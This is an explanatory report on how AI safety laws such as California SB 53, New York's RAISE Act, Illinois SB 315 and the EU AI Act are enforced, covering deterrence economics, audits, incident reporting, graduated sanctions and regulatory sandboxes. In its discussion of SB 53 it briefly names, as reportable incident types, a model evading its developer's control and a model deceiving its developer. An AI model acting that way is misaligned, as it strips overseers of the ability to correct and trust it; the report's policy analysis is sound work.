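# Enforcing AI Safety Rules: Regulatory Sandboxes, Audits, Incident Reporting and Graduated Sanctions

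## What it takes to enforce an AI safety rule

Public authorities enforce AI safety rules by finding, proving, correcting and punishing breaches of the laws on how companies build and release artificial intelligence. For years, the largest AI developers' safety promises were mostly voluntary. The developers published documents describing how they would test a new model (the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot) for dangerous abilities, and what they would do if the tests went badly. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have enacted laws that turn some of those promises into legal duties.

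A duty deters companies only if they expect a breach to have consequences for them, which depends on what the authorities can find out and do. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from fines or rules. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation examines the firm's compliance or safety practices. Developers may have to report serious incidents, employees may report their employers, and regulators may open their own investigations. Graduated sanctions start with a mild measure, such as advice or a warning, and become harsher if the breach is serious, repeated or left uncorrected. Having these tools in law does not guarantee that they deter unsafe releases.

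### The main laws

California was the first state to act, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The policy database AGORA reproduces its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, have heavier duties. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that documents its protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's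 control.

New York and Illinois copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the result as a common regulatory template across the three states.

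The EU's AI Act is much broader. One set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Another covers high-risk AI systems, which have sensitive uses such as hiring, credit or medical devices. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, delayed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

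| Law | Who it covers | Core duty | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers of these models | Document the model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks | AI Office, part of the European Commission | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers and professional users | Meet detailed requirements, such as risk management and human oversight | Mainly national authorities | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (inside regulated products) |
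| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Same, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; state emergency agency | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

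The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, delays both the audit and the framework duty to the same day in 2028. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) mentions the delay only for the audit. Lighter obligations start in 2027, including a disclosure statement that every large developer must file to operate in the state. So in December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws that binds a developer to its framework.

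The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, though Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that there were dozens of bills across the two chambers. The same month, Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* a draft that would place a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A law like this could shrink or remove the state rows of the table, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterms but thinks a federal standard could now follow.

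### One breach, from duty to correction

Suppose a company is large enough that all of SB 53 applies to it. Its published framework promises that before each major release, an outside team will test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch and the outside team needs five more weeks, so the company releases its model without the test. Nobody is hurt. For the law to work in this case, five things are needed, in order: a duty, detection, proof, a sanction and a correction.

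SB 53 does not itself require a biological weapons test, but it requires the company to comply with its own framework and makes failure to do so punishable. The company therefore had to run the test only because its own framework promised one. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", there might have been no breach. The company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Arguably, it could have removed the test, released the model, and told the public some weeks later. A regulatory sandbox can help at this stage because the firm and the regulator work out what a rule requires of a particular product before it reaches the market.

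Detection is harder. When it releases the model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A careful reader could compare the report with the framework and notice a gap. But the report contains only summaries, and the company may redact whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Redactions about biological weapons testing are among the easiest to justify.

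Incident reports would not reveal this breach either, because a skipped test is not a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An employee is the most likely person to reveal the breach. The statute protects staff responsible for assessing or managing these risks when they tell the Attorney General about a violation, and they would know that the outside team never finished. An Illinois-style auditor should also catch the omission, though a yearly audit might come many months after the release.

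Even if an employee comes forward, the Attorney General still has to prove the case in a civil action. The company may argue that its own staff ran an equivalent test, or that the release was a minor update and not a major one. The company also holds the evidence that would settle such points, including test logs, contracts with the outside team and the minutes of the release decision. Audits can gather some of it in advance, and investigations can compel the rest. SB 53 creates no inspection power, so California would have to rely on the Attorney General's general powers, whereas the EU's AI Office can inspect the premises of some of the firms it supervises. The case is easier if the company lied, because a materially false statement about compliance with its framework is a separate violation, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

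Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law also rule out private lawsuits under their terms. If that office has other priorities, the breach goes unpunished, however good the evidence. All three laws scale the penalty to the severity of the violation, and New York and Illinois raise the cap for repeat violations, a modest version of graduated sanctions.

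A penalty may not correct the violation, because the invented company could pay it, leave the model on sale and never run the test. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, so an order to test or withdraw the model would need some other legal basis. The European Union's 2026 amendment goes further by letting the AI Office order corrective action for the AI systems it directly supervises and charge the operator for each day of delay. Graduated sanctions also aim to get the problem corrected, but they start with milder steps, so a firm that fixes the problem after a warning need never face the harsher ones.

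All of this happens after the release. None of the three state laws requires an official to judge a model safe before it is released, so if the missing test would have found a real danger, the public has been exposed to it since launch. The laws can prevent an unsafe release only by deterrence, which works only if the company thinks through this sequence beforehand and decides that the five weeks are worth it.

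### Why AI is hard to police

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, starts from the premise that the companies know far more than the state does. Because frontier developers hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. This arrangement is reasonable, but the checking is the harder part, because an official who reads a developer's summary of its own test has little to compare it with.

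Checking takes skilled people, and the clearest evidence of a shortage of working regulators comes from Europe. One of the EU's stated reasons for postponing the high-risk duties was that member states had been slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce them. Technical standards were also late. In the US, California and Illinois gave the work to existing emergency-management agencies, and New York gave it to an existing financial regulator. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. That should help with funding but may not help much with hiring, because developers also want the people who can judge a biological risk test. Among those who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one has gone to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

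AI products also change faster than legal proceedings. In *What is California's AI safety law?*, Brookings asks whether regulators can keep pace with models that evolve on monthly cycles, and a lawsuit over one skipped test could easily outlast the model's time on the market. Writing more detailed rules is not an easy solution, because governments face what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

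Evidence is weaker when the harm is rare. A factory inspector can count injuries before and after a visit. But the state AI laws concern single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and in most years there will be none, whether developers have been careful or reckless. A regulator therefore has to act on warning signs, such as missing tests and weak security, and persuade a court that they matter before any such incident has happened.

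Finally, there are very few firms to regulate. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A small office can follow each one closely. But each is rich enough to fight a case for years, and a regulator that depends on their cooperation for information may hesitate to start one. Regulators will also find it hard to learn what works, because there is no large group of similar unregulated companies for comparison. Some critics add that a company might keep its training runs or its revenue just under the law's thresholds.

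These conditions explain the interest in pragmatic strategies that get more compliance from each hour of officials' time. Developers can pay for audits, insiders can report possible violations, and a regulator can start with a warning and reserve legal action for firms that ignore it.

### Four things that count as success

People who call an enforcement tool effective may mean that it got paperwork filed, changed practice, prevented an unsafe release, or reduced harm. Later sections sort their findings by these four outcomes.

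In the invented case, the company had put its framework online, and its transparency report may well have met every formal requirement. Filings tend to dominate early accounts of a new law because they are easy to count, but a filing can lack substance. Brookings asks whether transparency reports under SB 53 will "drift toward boilerplate".

A rule changes practice when it leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as waiting the five weeks for the outside team. Many developers ran safety tests before any law required them, so to show that SB 53 caused a test in 2026, one would need to know whether the company would have run it anyway.

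To prevent an unsafe release, the test also has to be good enough to reveal the danger, and the company has to respond by holding the model back or fixing it. A company can run every test it promised, get an alarming result, and still release the model, arguing that its safeguards are sufficient.

Harm reduced means fewer people hurt or less damage done. A regulator can stop a release without reducing harm, because a competitor may release a model with the same dangerous ability a month later, or nobody might ever have misused the first one. For catastrophic risks, a reduction in harm is almost impossible to observe over a short period.

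## How penalties are meant to deter, and why regulators escalate them

The company that skipped its biological weapons test did so because a rival was about to launch. Whether a penalty could have deterred it depends on how much those five weeks were worth to it and how much it expected to lose by breaking its promise. The usual framework for this comparison comes from Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources, and he saw no need for a special theory of the criminal mind. He also counted tax evasion and other white-collar offences as crime, so his model applies easily to a company deciding whether to run a safety test.

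### The expected penalty

Call the company's gain from a breach G, the chance that the authorities catch and sanction it p, and the penalty F. A company that breaks the rule collects G and runs a risk p of paying F, so on average it comes out ahead by G − pF. If it cares only about money, it complies when

G < p × F

If, for illustration, the five weeks' head start is worth $50 million and p is 20%, the penalty must exceed $250 million to deter the breach, because a fifth of $250 million is $50 million. A penalty of $1 million, SB 53's cap for a single violation, is too small at any p, since even a company certain to pay it would be $49 million better off. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which deters the breach once p passes about 8.3%.

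The penalty needed to deter the company also depends on whether it keeps its gain and when it pays. If the authorities also take away the gain, for example by forcing the model off the market before it has earned anything, the company keeps its $50 million only when it escapes detection, and a penalty above $200 million is enough. If the company keeps the gain but pays the penalty three years after the release, and it discounts future money by 10% a year, the penalty has to exceed about $333 million to deter it.

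In the formula, doubling p deters as much as doubling F. But a higher p takes more investigators and more court time, while a larger fine costs the government almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to lower p towards zero and raise F to compensate. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders so harshly but caught so few of them.

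People with experience of the courts tend to believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In Becker's model, this is true only if offenders enjoy risk. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to harsher penalties than to a higher chance of punishment. It is unclear which group AI developers belong to, since the same company may have a cautious legal department and a founder who has risked the whole business on one model.

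### A lower price for owning up

The discussion so far assumes that the authorities must find every breach themselves. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) also let offenders report themselves. They proposed charging a company that does so a guaranteed penalty just below p times F, the average fine it would expect if it stayed silent.

With the same numbers, a company that faces a 20% chance of a $600 million penalty expects to lose $120 million. Suppose the regulator will settle for $119 million with any company that comes forward. A company that has already broken the rule now does slightly better, on average, by reporting. A company still deciding whether to break the rule expects to lose at least $119 million to gain $50 million, so it still complies, and the discount barely weakens deterrence.

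The regulator gains a good deal from self-reporting. If ten releases over several years were each worth more than $120 million to the developer, the threat of a penalty would fail every time. Without self-reporting, the regulator would catch two of the ten companies and collect $1.2 billion. With it, all ten would report, and the regulator would collect $1.19 billion without having to detect anyone. Kaplow and Shavell count the saving on detection as one advantage of their scheme. The other is that companies face a known penalty instead of a gamble. For dangerous AI models there may be a further benefit, because the regulator learns of ten untested models instead of two, perhaps early enough to act.

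However, the discount works only if staying silent is risky. If a company that keeps quiet has a 2% chance of getting caught, the regulator can ask for no more than about $12 million from one that confesses. With a 20% chance and a $1 million cap, it must ask for less than $200,000. A company will also consider the lawsuits and lost customers that may follow a confession, so the real discount would have to be larger. Laws that require companies to report incidents also depend on companies having something to fear from staying silent.

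### Harrington's two groups

This arithmetic does not explain why a regulator should treat a second breach more harshly than a first. If pF always exceeds G, a company that weighs only money never commits a first breach. Escalation becomes useful when the regulator cannot make F large enough.

The economist Winston Harrington took up this problem in 1988, after looking at how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treated polluters. *Regulatory Dealing*, a later paper, describes what economists call the Harrington paradox. The EPA rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the penalties a pursued firm could expect were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied a significant part of the time.

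Harrington's explanation was that regulators sort firms by their record. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes the model as two groups of firms that face different inspection chances and fines. Firms move between the groups depending on whether inspectors find them in compliance.

An invented example shows where a regulator's leverage comes from. An authority can fine AI companies up to $1 million a quarter for a recurring breach, such as weak security around their models. Each quarter, a company with a good record has a 10% chance of being inspected. If it fails, it isn't fined but moves to a closely watched group, where the chance of inspection is 50% and each failure brings the full $1 million fine. A company leaves this group by passing one inspection.

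A company that never complies ends up in the closely watched group for good, where it pays an average of $500,000 a quarter. It can instead ignore the rule while in the relaxed group and obey it while in the watched group. On average, it would then spend ten quarters in the relaxed group before failing an inspection and two in the watched group before passing one, so it would pay for compliance in only two quarters out of twelve. This is cheaper than never complying as long as a quarter's compliance costs less than $3 million. The authority can therefore get the company to spend up to six times the expected fine on a quarter's compliance, because complying also lets it return to the relaxed group.

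The company in this example still breaks the rule five-sixths of the time. The leverage also depends on how much the company values future money. If it values money in each quarter at only 90% of money in the quarter before, it will comply only if compliance costs no more than about $1.7 million.

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model in a laboratory, with participants who moved between two inspection groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and the researchers could explain the difference with a simple model of people who calculate imperfectly. A regulator should probably expect the same from companies, and should not set inspection rates on the assumption that every firm calculates perfectly.

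*Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation of the paradox, in which the agency tolerates breaches in some contexts to obtain more compliance in others. An AI regulator might, for instance, overlook late paperwork from a developer that keeps its promises about outside testing. Leniency that looks like weakness could therefore be part of a bargain, although an outsider would struggle to tell which it was.

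Shimshack and Ward (2018) complicate the case for escalation further. They asked when harsher treatment of frequent violators maximises compliance. Threatening a firm that seldom breaks the rules costs the regulator little because it seldom has to impose the sanction, whereas it must sanction a habitual offender repeatedly. When they applied this reasoning to the US Clean Water Act, an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when directed at infrequent violators as when directed at frequent ones. The advantage came from the lower cost of sanctions, since infrequent violators were not more responsive to the threat. The lightly watched group in the example above, which faces no penalty for a first failure, may therefore need closer monitoring.

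For AI, Harrington's mechanism suits routine duties such as security and reporting better than a single high-stakes release. With sixfold leverage, a $1 million fine was enough to offset a $3 million compliance cost, but the hypothetical company's head start was worth $50 million. The mechanism also depends on inspections, which SB 53 does not provide for.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes a regulator with more levels of enforcement than the two in Harrington's model, arranged as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. The pyramid narrows because the regulator expects to use each measure less often than the milder one below it.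 It moves up only when the firm refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once the firm has put things right. Norway's pollution authority worked in much this way in the early 2000s. Except in extraordinarily severe cases, it warned violators first and prosecuted only those that still did not comply.

Ayres and Braithwaite observed that firms break rules for different reasons. Some calculate, as Becker assumed, but others are disorganised or have misunderstood the rule, and a regulator cannot tell them apart at the outset. Persuasion is a cheap way to find out, and it avoids antagonising managers who would have obeyed anyway. *Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on environmental enforcement, draws on a substantial literature finding that small monetary incentives crowd out people's own willingness to obey. According to the paper, making penalties more certain or more severe can backfire where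 enforcement is weak, while greater certainty works better where enforcement is already strong. A $1 million fine for a company with billions in revenue, for example, could sour its relations with the regulator without being large enough to change its decisions.

Mild sanctions depend on the threat of severe ones. Suppose a regulator has caught a company selling a model without a required test, and the model will earn the company $50 million if it stays on sale. The regulator can send a warning, then impose a $10 million fine, then suspend sales, which would cost the company $400 million. A company that thinks there is a 25% chance of suspension expects to lose $110 million if it ignores both the warning and the fine. It will run the test when the warning arrives, because it has no reason to pay the fine first. A company that puts the chance at 5% expects to lose only $30 million, so it ignores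 the warning. The break-even chance is 10%. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that regulators with the most drastic sanctions in reserve can do most of their work by talking. By that standard California is badly placed, because SB 53 provides for no sanction more severe than a fine.

The pyramid can also weaken the deterrence described by Becker's formula. If a company knows that the response to a first breach is a friendly conversation, F for that breach is close to zero, so the penalty does little to deter it. This is a minor problem when the company can correct the breach later, as with a missing document, but a serious one when a single release could do irreversible harm, particularly if the developer lets people download the model and so cannot recall it. Ayres and Braithwaite allowed regulators to start higher up the pyramid for grave breaches. An AI regulator following them would have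 to announce in advance which breaches those are, so that companies do not count on a warning.

### Where the theory runs into trouble

A large penalty gives a company a reason to avoid breaches, but also to hide them. Suppose a company facing the $600 million penalty can cut its chance of detection from 20% to 5% by editing its records and restricting who knows about the missing test. Its expected penalty drops from $120 million to $30 million, so the breach is profitable if the cover-up costs less than $20 million. The self-reporting discount would not persuade the company to report, because a company that expects to pay less than $50 million in total will turn down an offer to settle for $119 million. The regulator needs to punish concealment separately, as SB 53 does for materially false statements, and it needs sources of information that the company does not control.

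Such sources are scarcest for models that a company uses only in-house. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a public release produces user reports, outside research and press coverage, while internal use produces none. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use but provides no independent way to verify them. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, has inspectors at the plants. If p is 2% for a breach inside the company, the expected value of a $600 million penalty is only $12 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion to outweigh a gain of $50 million.

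Companies may also misjudge p. Deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of p, and a law with no enforcement history gives it very little evidence to go on. A developer that guesses 5% when the true figure is 20% will break the rule even though the $600 million penalty should have deterred it. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, covers this kind of imperfect knowledge. The problem is serious for a new regulator but one of the easier ones to fix, because there are only a handful of developers and a well-publicised early case can raise all their estimates at once.

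Raising F to make up for a low p has limits, because judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, as Becker himself noted. A higher F can therefore lower p. If doubling the penalty from $600 million to $1.2 billion made judges so reluctant that p fell from 20% to 8%, the expected penalty would fall from $120 million to $96 million. Regulators also settle for less than the law allows. Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* found that 36% of US Clean Air Act violations were profitable even after fines, although the EPA could legally have charged more in every one of those cases. A company estimating F should look at what regulators have actually collected, because the legal maximum may be misleading.

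The company's gain is just as hard to estimate, because it depends on what competitors do. Kwon and Casper describe strong incentives to use the most capable models internally when a lead in capability could be decisive, and a race to release new products presumably has a similar effect. Suppose the five weeks are worth $50 million if the rival also waits for its safety tests, but $200 million if the rival skips them and would otherwise take the market. With an expected penalty of $120 million, each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both complying and both cheating are stable outcomes. In a race like this, enforcement against one company can lower the gain from cheating for everyone else, but it can also fail completely if the companies doubt that the regulator will treat their rivals the same way.

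Finally, the top of the pyramid may be too drastic to use. Taking a widely used AI model off the market would hurt hospitals, schools and software firms that had done nothing wrong, and the developer knows this. If the developer concludes that the regulator will never do it, warning letters lose their force too. Regulators do sometimes take a product off the market. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. After one of Cruise's vehicles dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California suspended its permits for driverless testing and deployment. Cruise later admitted that its report to federal regulators had left out the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. But California had a permit to suspend, and far fewer people relied on Cruise's cars than rely on a leading AI model. A regulator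 could make its threat against such a model more believable by adding intermediate steps, such as blocking new customers or a single risky feature before the whole product.

### A simulated regulator

The Cruise shutdown is also one of the precedents for a simulated AI market that Dave and colleagues built. It has six fictional AI companies, an organisation that tests their models, a media outlet, four types of funder, 51 groups of customers and one regulator. Each run covers 40 months. In one version, language models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the companies' strategy teams, the funders and the regulator, while the customers and the media follow fixed rules. A cheaper version replaces the language models with fixed rules.

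Every month the regulator can do nothing or pick a measure from a pyramid like Ayres and Braithwaite's. It can ask for voluntary commitments, publish an advisory, require safety disclosures, commission an audit or impose a financial sanction. It can also open an emergency investigation. It bases its choice on test scores, market shares, recent incidents and headlines, but it cannot see the companies' budgets or the true abilities of their models. Its audits are advisory and cannot block a release, though an audit makes the company's research 15% less efficient for three months. A sanction also hampers research and cuts funding by 10%.

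In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month. The regulator commissioned an audit five months later, long after customers had reacted. By the end of the run, the company had recovered to about 68% of the market.

Dave and colleagues designed the simulation to study whether keeping test questions private makes a model's scores a better guide to customer satisfaction. In the language-model version, private questions narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests and widened it on the other three. They also tried removing the regulator, but the effects on market concentration were small or changed direction from one run to the next, so they drew no conclusion.

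This is not evidence that regulators make no difference, because the monthly briefings for the companies that language models play do not mention the regulator's actions. Those companies can notice that their research has slowed, but they are not told why, so the threat of sanctions cannot deter them. In the rule-based version, companies react because Dave and colleagues programmed them to. Each measure against a company over the previous five months moves two percentage points of its budget from research to safety, up to a limit of six. The code also assumes that a company under sanction is a quarter less likely to have an incident in a given month.

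A simulation can still help work out what a set of assumptions implies, especially when several companies react to one another and the algebra becomes unmanageable. Dave and colleagues present theirs as a source of hypotheses and make no predictions about real markets. To study deterrence, researchers would have to tell the simulated companies about the penalties, vary p and F between runs, and record how often the companies cut corners on safety. Dave and colleagues outline a similar experiment but have not run it. In their version, a company commits to a level of safety spending, and the regulator later checks and penalises any shortfall. The results would show how language models playing companies respond to written threats, and real executives might respond differently. The simulation would also need whistleblowers, who would raise p, and a second jurisdiction to which a company could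 move.

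## Regulatory sandboxes

The enforcement pyramid starts with advice, partly to help firms that have misread a rule. A regulatory sandbox gives firms that advice earlier, in the months before a product goes on sale, when the product is still cheap to change.

*AI regulatory sandboxes*, a note by Marcelin for the European Parliament's research service, traces the idea to British rules on financial technology in 2016. Regulators in energy, transport, telecommunications and health have used it since. The term now covers two quite different arrangements. In the EU's AI sandboxes, the rules stay in force, and the firm gets help in meeting them and some protection from fines. In several American programmes, the government relaxes or suspends the rules.

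### Through an EU sandbox, step by step

Suppose a 40-person firm is building software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the firm's legal duties will include providing for human oversight. Neither the firm nor its lawyer knows whether a recruiter who looks only at the top 20 of 900 ranked candidates would satisfy that duty, because no authority has yet decided the question.

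A firm applies to its national sandbox, and the authority must answer within three months under the amended law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. Small firms pay nothing unless their project causes exceptional costs. The European Commission adopted a regulation with the detailed rules on 10 November 2026. The regulation's preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), lets authorities charge larger firms the actual cost of the service and gives rejected applicants a right of appeal. The sandbox is for products that are not yet on the market. An earlier draft of the detailed rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), also admitted products already on sale if the firm was about to modify them substantially.

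The authority then chooses among the applicants. It considers whether the firm faces a real legal or practical difficulty, how much regulators and the rest of the sector would learn, whether the project serves the public interest, and how mature and novel it is. A new way of complying with the law or improving safety also counts as novel. The harm a product could do is not one of the common criteria, although an authority may add its own criteria if it can justify them. The hiring firm has a good chance of being chosen, because many other firms need an answer to its question about oversight.

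Next, the firm and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, methods and timetable. Under the Commission's draft, the plan would also have included an end date, a list of the legal requirements the project would cover, safeguards against risk and, where necessary, a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The hiring firm's plan might include two months of tests on old applications, then two months of live use at one employer, with a recruiter reading every rejected application. The plan needs careful drafting because the firm's protection from fines depends on following it.

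During testing, the authority gives guidance and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the project uses personal data, the data protection authority also takes part. Article 59 of the AI Act also lets some public-interest projects reuse personal data collected for another purpose, as long as the data stay in an isolated environment and the firm deletes them afterwards. A commercial hiring tool would probably not qualify. The firm and the authority must agree on specific safeguards before any live test.

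If testing turns up a significant risk, the firm has to reduce it. For example, if the software marks down applicants who took career breaks, and this mostly affects women, the authority can require a fix. If no effective fix is possible, it can suspend the test or end the firm's participation. The authority also keeps its ordinary supervisory and corrective powers throughout, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, an unofficial version of the main article as amended.

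At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the firm's activities, results and lessons learned. The firm can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It may show both documents to a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, or to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. These bodies must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. A hiring tool's developer normally assesses its own compliance, so for this firm the report would matter mainly if a market surveillance authority checked the tool.

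The exit report does not approve the product or create a legal presumption that it complies. A firm gets that presumption by following a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has recognised for the purpose. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to that month's update of *AI Act* (EPRS, 2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. Until the others are published, an exit report may be the best evidence of compliance a small firm can get.

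### What the firm is protected from

The authorities may not fine a firm for infringing the AI Act if it follows the plan, keeps to the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on complying with that law. For example, if the data protection authority helped to supervise the hiring firm's live test, it could not fine the firm for following its advice, but a labour inspectorate that had no part in the test could still impose a fine under the law it enforces.

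A firm that follows the plan exactly is still liable for damage. If the software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant during the live test, and national law entitles that person to compensation, the firm must pay. The sentence on liability covers both providers and prospective providers, but the sentence on fines mentions only prospective providers. An established company testing a new version of an existing product might therefore want to confirm that the rule on fines covers it before starting the test.

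The relief from fines is limited, because the AI Act largely leaves research, development and testing alone until a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A firm testing its software on old data in an office, for example, already had little to fear from the Act. The protection is most valuable during live tests, when the firm could also do real damage. Whether it continues after launch is unsettled, because the clause has no end date. A firm that launches a product exactly as the authority advised, and later turns out to have infringed the Act, would presumably argue that it still cannot be fined.

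For deterrence, the good-faith condition matters more than the amount of relief. A company that hides a bad test result from the authority loses the protection and faces the normal penalty, F, for the kind of breach a regulator most wants to deter. For an honest mistake, where there is little to deter, F is zero.

### Programmes that waive the rules

Utah, Texas and a federal bill follow the other approach, in which the government negotiates over the rule. The table compares their terms, as enacted or introduced, with the EU's.

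| Programme | Relief | Maximum length | What the authorities can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | No fines under the Act for firms that follow the plan and guidance in good faith | As long as the project needs; extendable | The test or the firm's participation, if no effective mitigation is possible; ordinary powers continue |
| Utah (2024 law) | Negotiated terms, such as lower fines or time to fix a violation | 12 months, plus one 12-month extension | Uses outside the agreed limits; breaches of any rule the agreement leaves in place |
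| Texas (in force January 2026) | No state action over breaches of waived laws | 36 months; extendable for good cause | Participation, for example if the system poses an undue risk to public safety; breaches of laws not waived |
| Federal SANDBOX Act (bill, September 2025) | Waiver or modification of federal rules | 2 years, renewable up to 10 in total | An agency could oppose a waiver, but the White House science office could overrule it |

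Utah's sandbox is the most like a contract. A company signs a regulatory mitigation agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The agreement specifies who may use the product, what safeguards apply and which legal consequences the state will reduce. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor deciding each time. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. This requirement limits the harm from early mistakes and produces data on how often the system and the doctors disagree.

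In Texas, the Department of Information Resources runs the sandbox, and participants report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. The state cannot waive the central prohibitions of the law that created the sandbox, such as the ban on developing AI systems with the intent of encouraging people to harm themselves. For other rules, a waiver removes the threat of state penalties for the conduct it covers, so a firm's remaining reasons for caution are the risk of losing its place in the sandbox, private lawsuits and whatever law still applies.

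A firm removed from a waiver programme loses its exemption, and the ordinary rules apply to it again. It has to stop offering its product if those rules ban it, but if they only require a licence or some paperwork, the firm can comply and carry on. By contrast, an EU authority that suspends a test stops the activity directly.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would go furthest. The agency that understands a rule best would not make the final decision on waiving it. A firm would have to explain how it would control the risks, but a ten-year exemption would outlast several generations of AI models, so that explanation might barely apply to the product the firm was selling by the eighth year.

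Europe has waiver programmes too. Germany uses "experimentation clauses", which temporarily suspend a legal requirement for a trial. On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in every sector, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles, which are not binding, allow temporary exemptions and call for countries to have procedures for ending experiments that fail or could cause harm. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that the September proposal behind them was a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If so, exemptions tested in sandboxes could become permanent changes to the law, which makes it important to measure their effect on safety during the trials.

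### Spain and Germany try it out

Spain opened the EU's first AI sandbox in 2025 and closed it on 12 June 2026. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) reports 44 applications. According to Marcelin, the sandbox admitted 12 high-risk systems, and 11 of them finished. In three phases, participants received training and advice on their legal duties, analysed and adapted their systems, and checked them against the AI Act.

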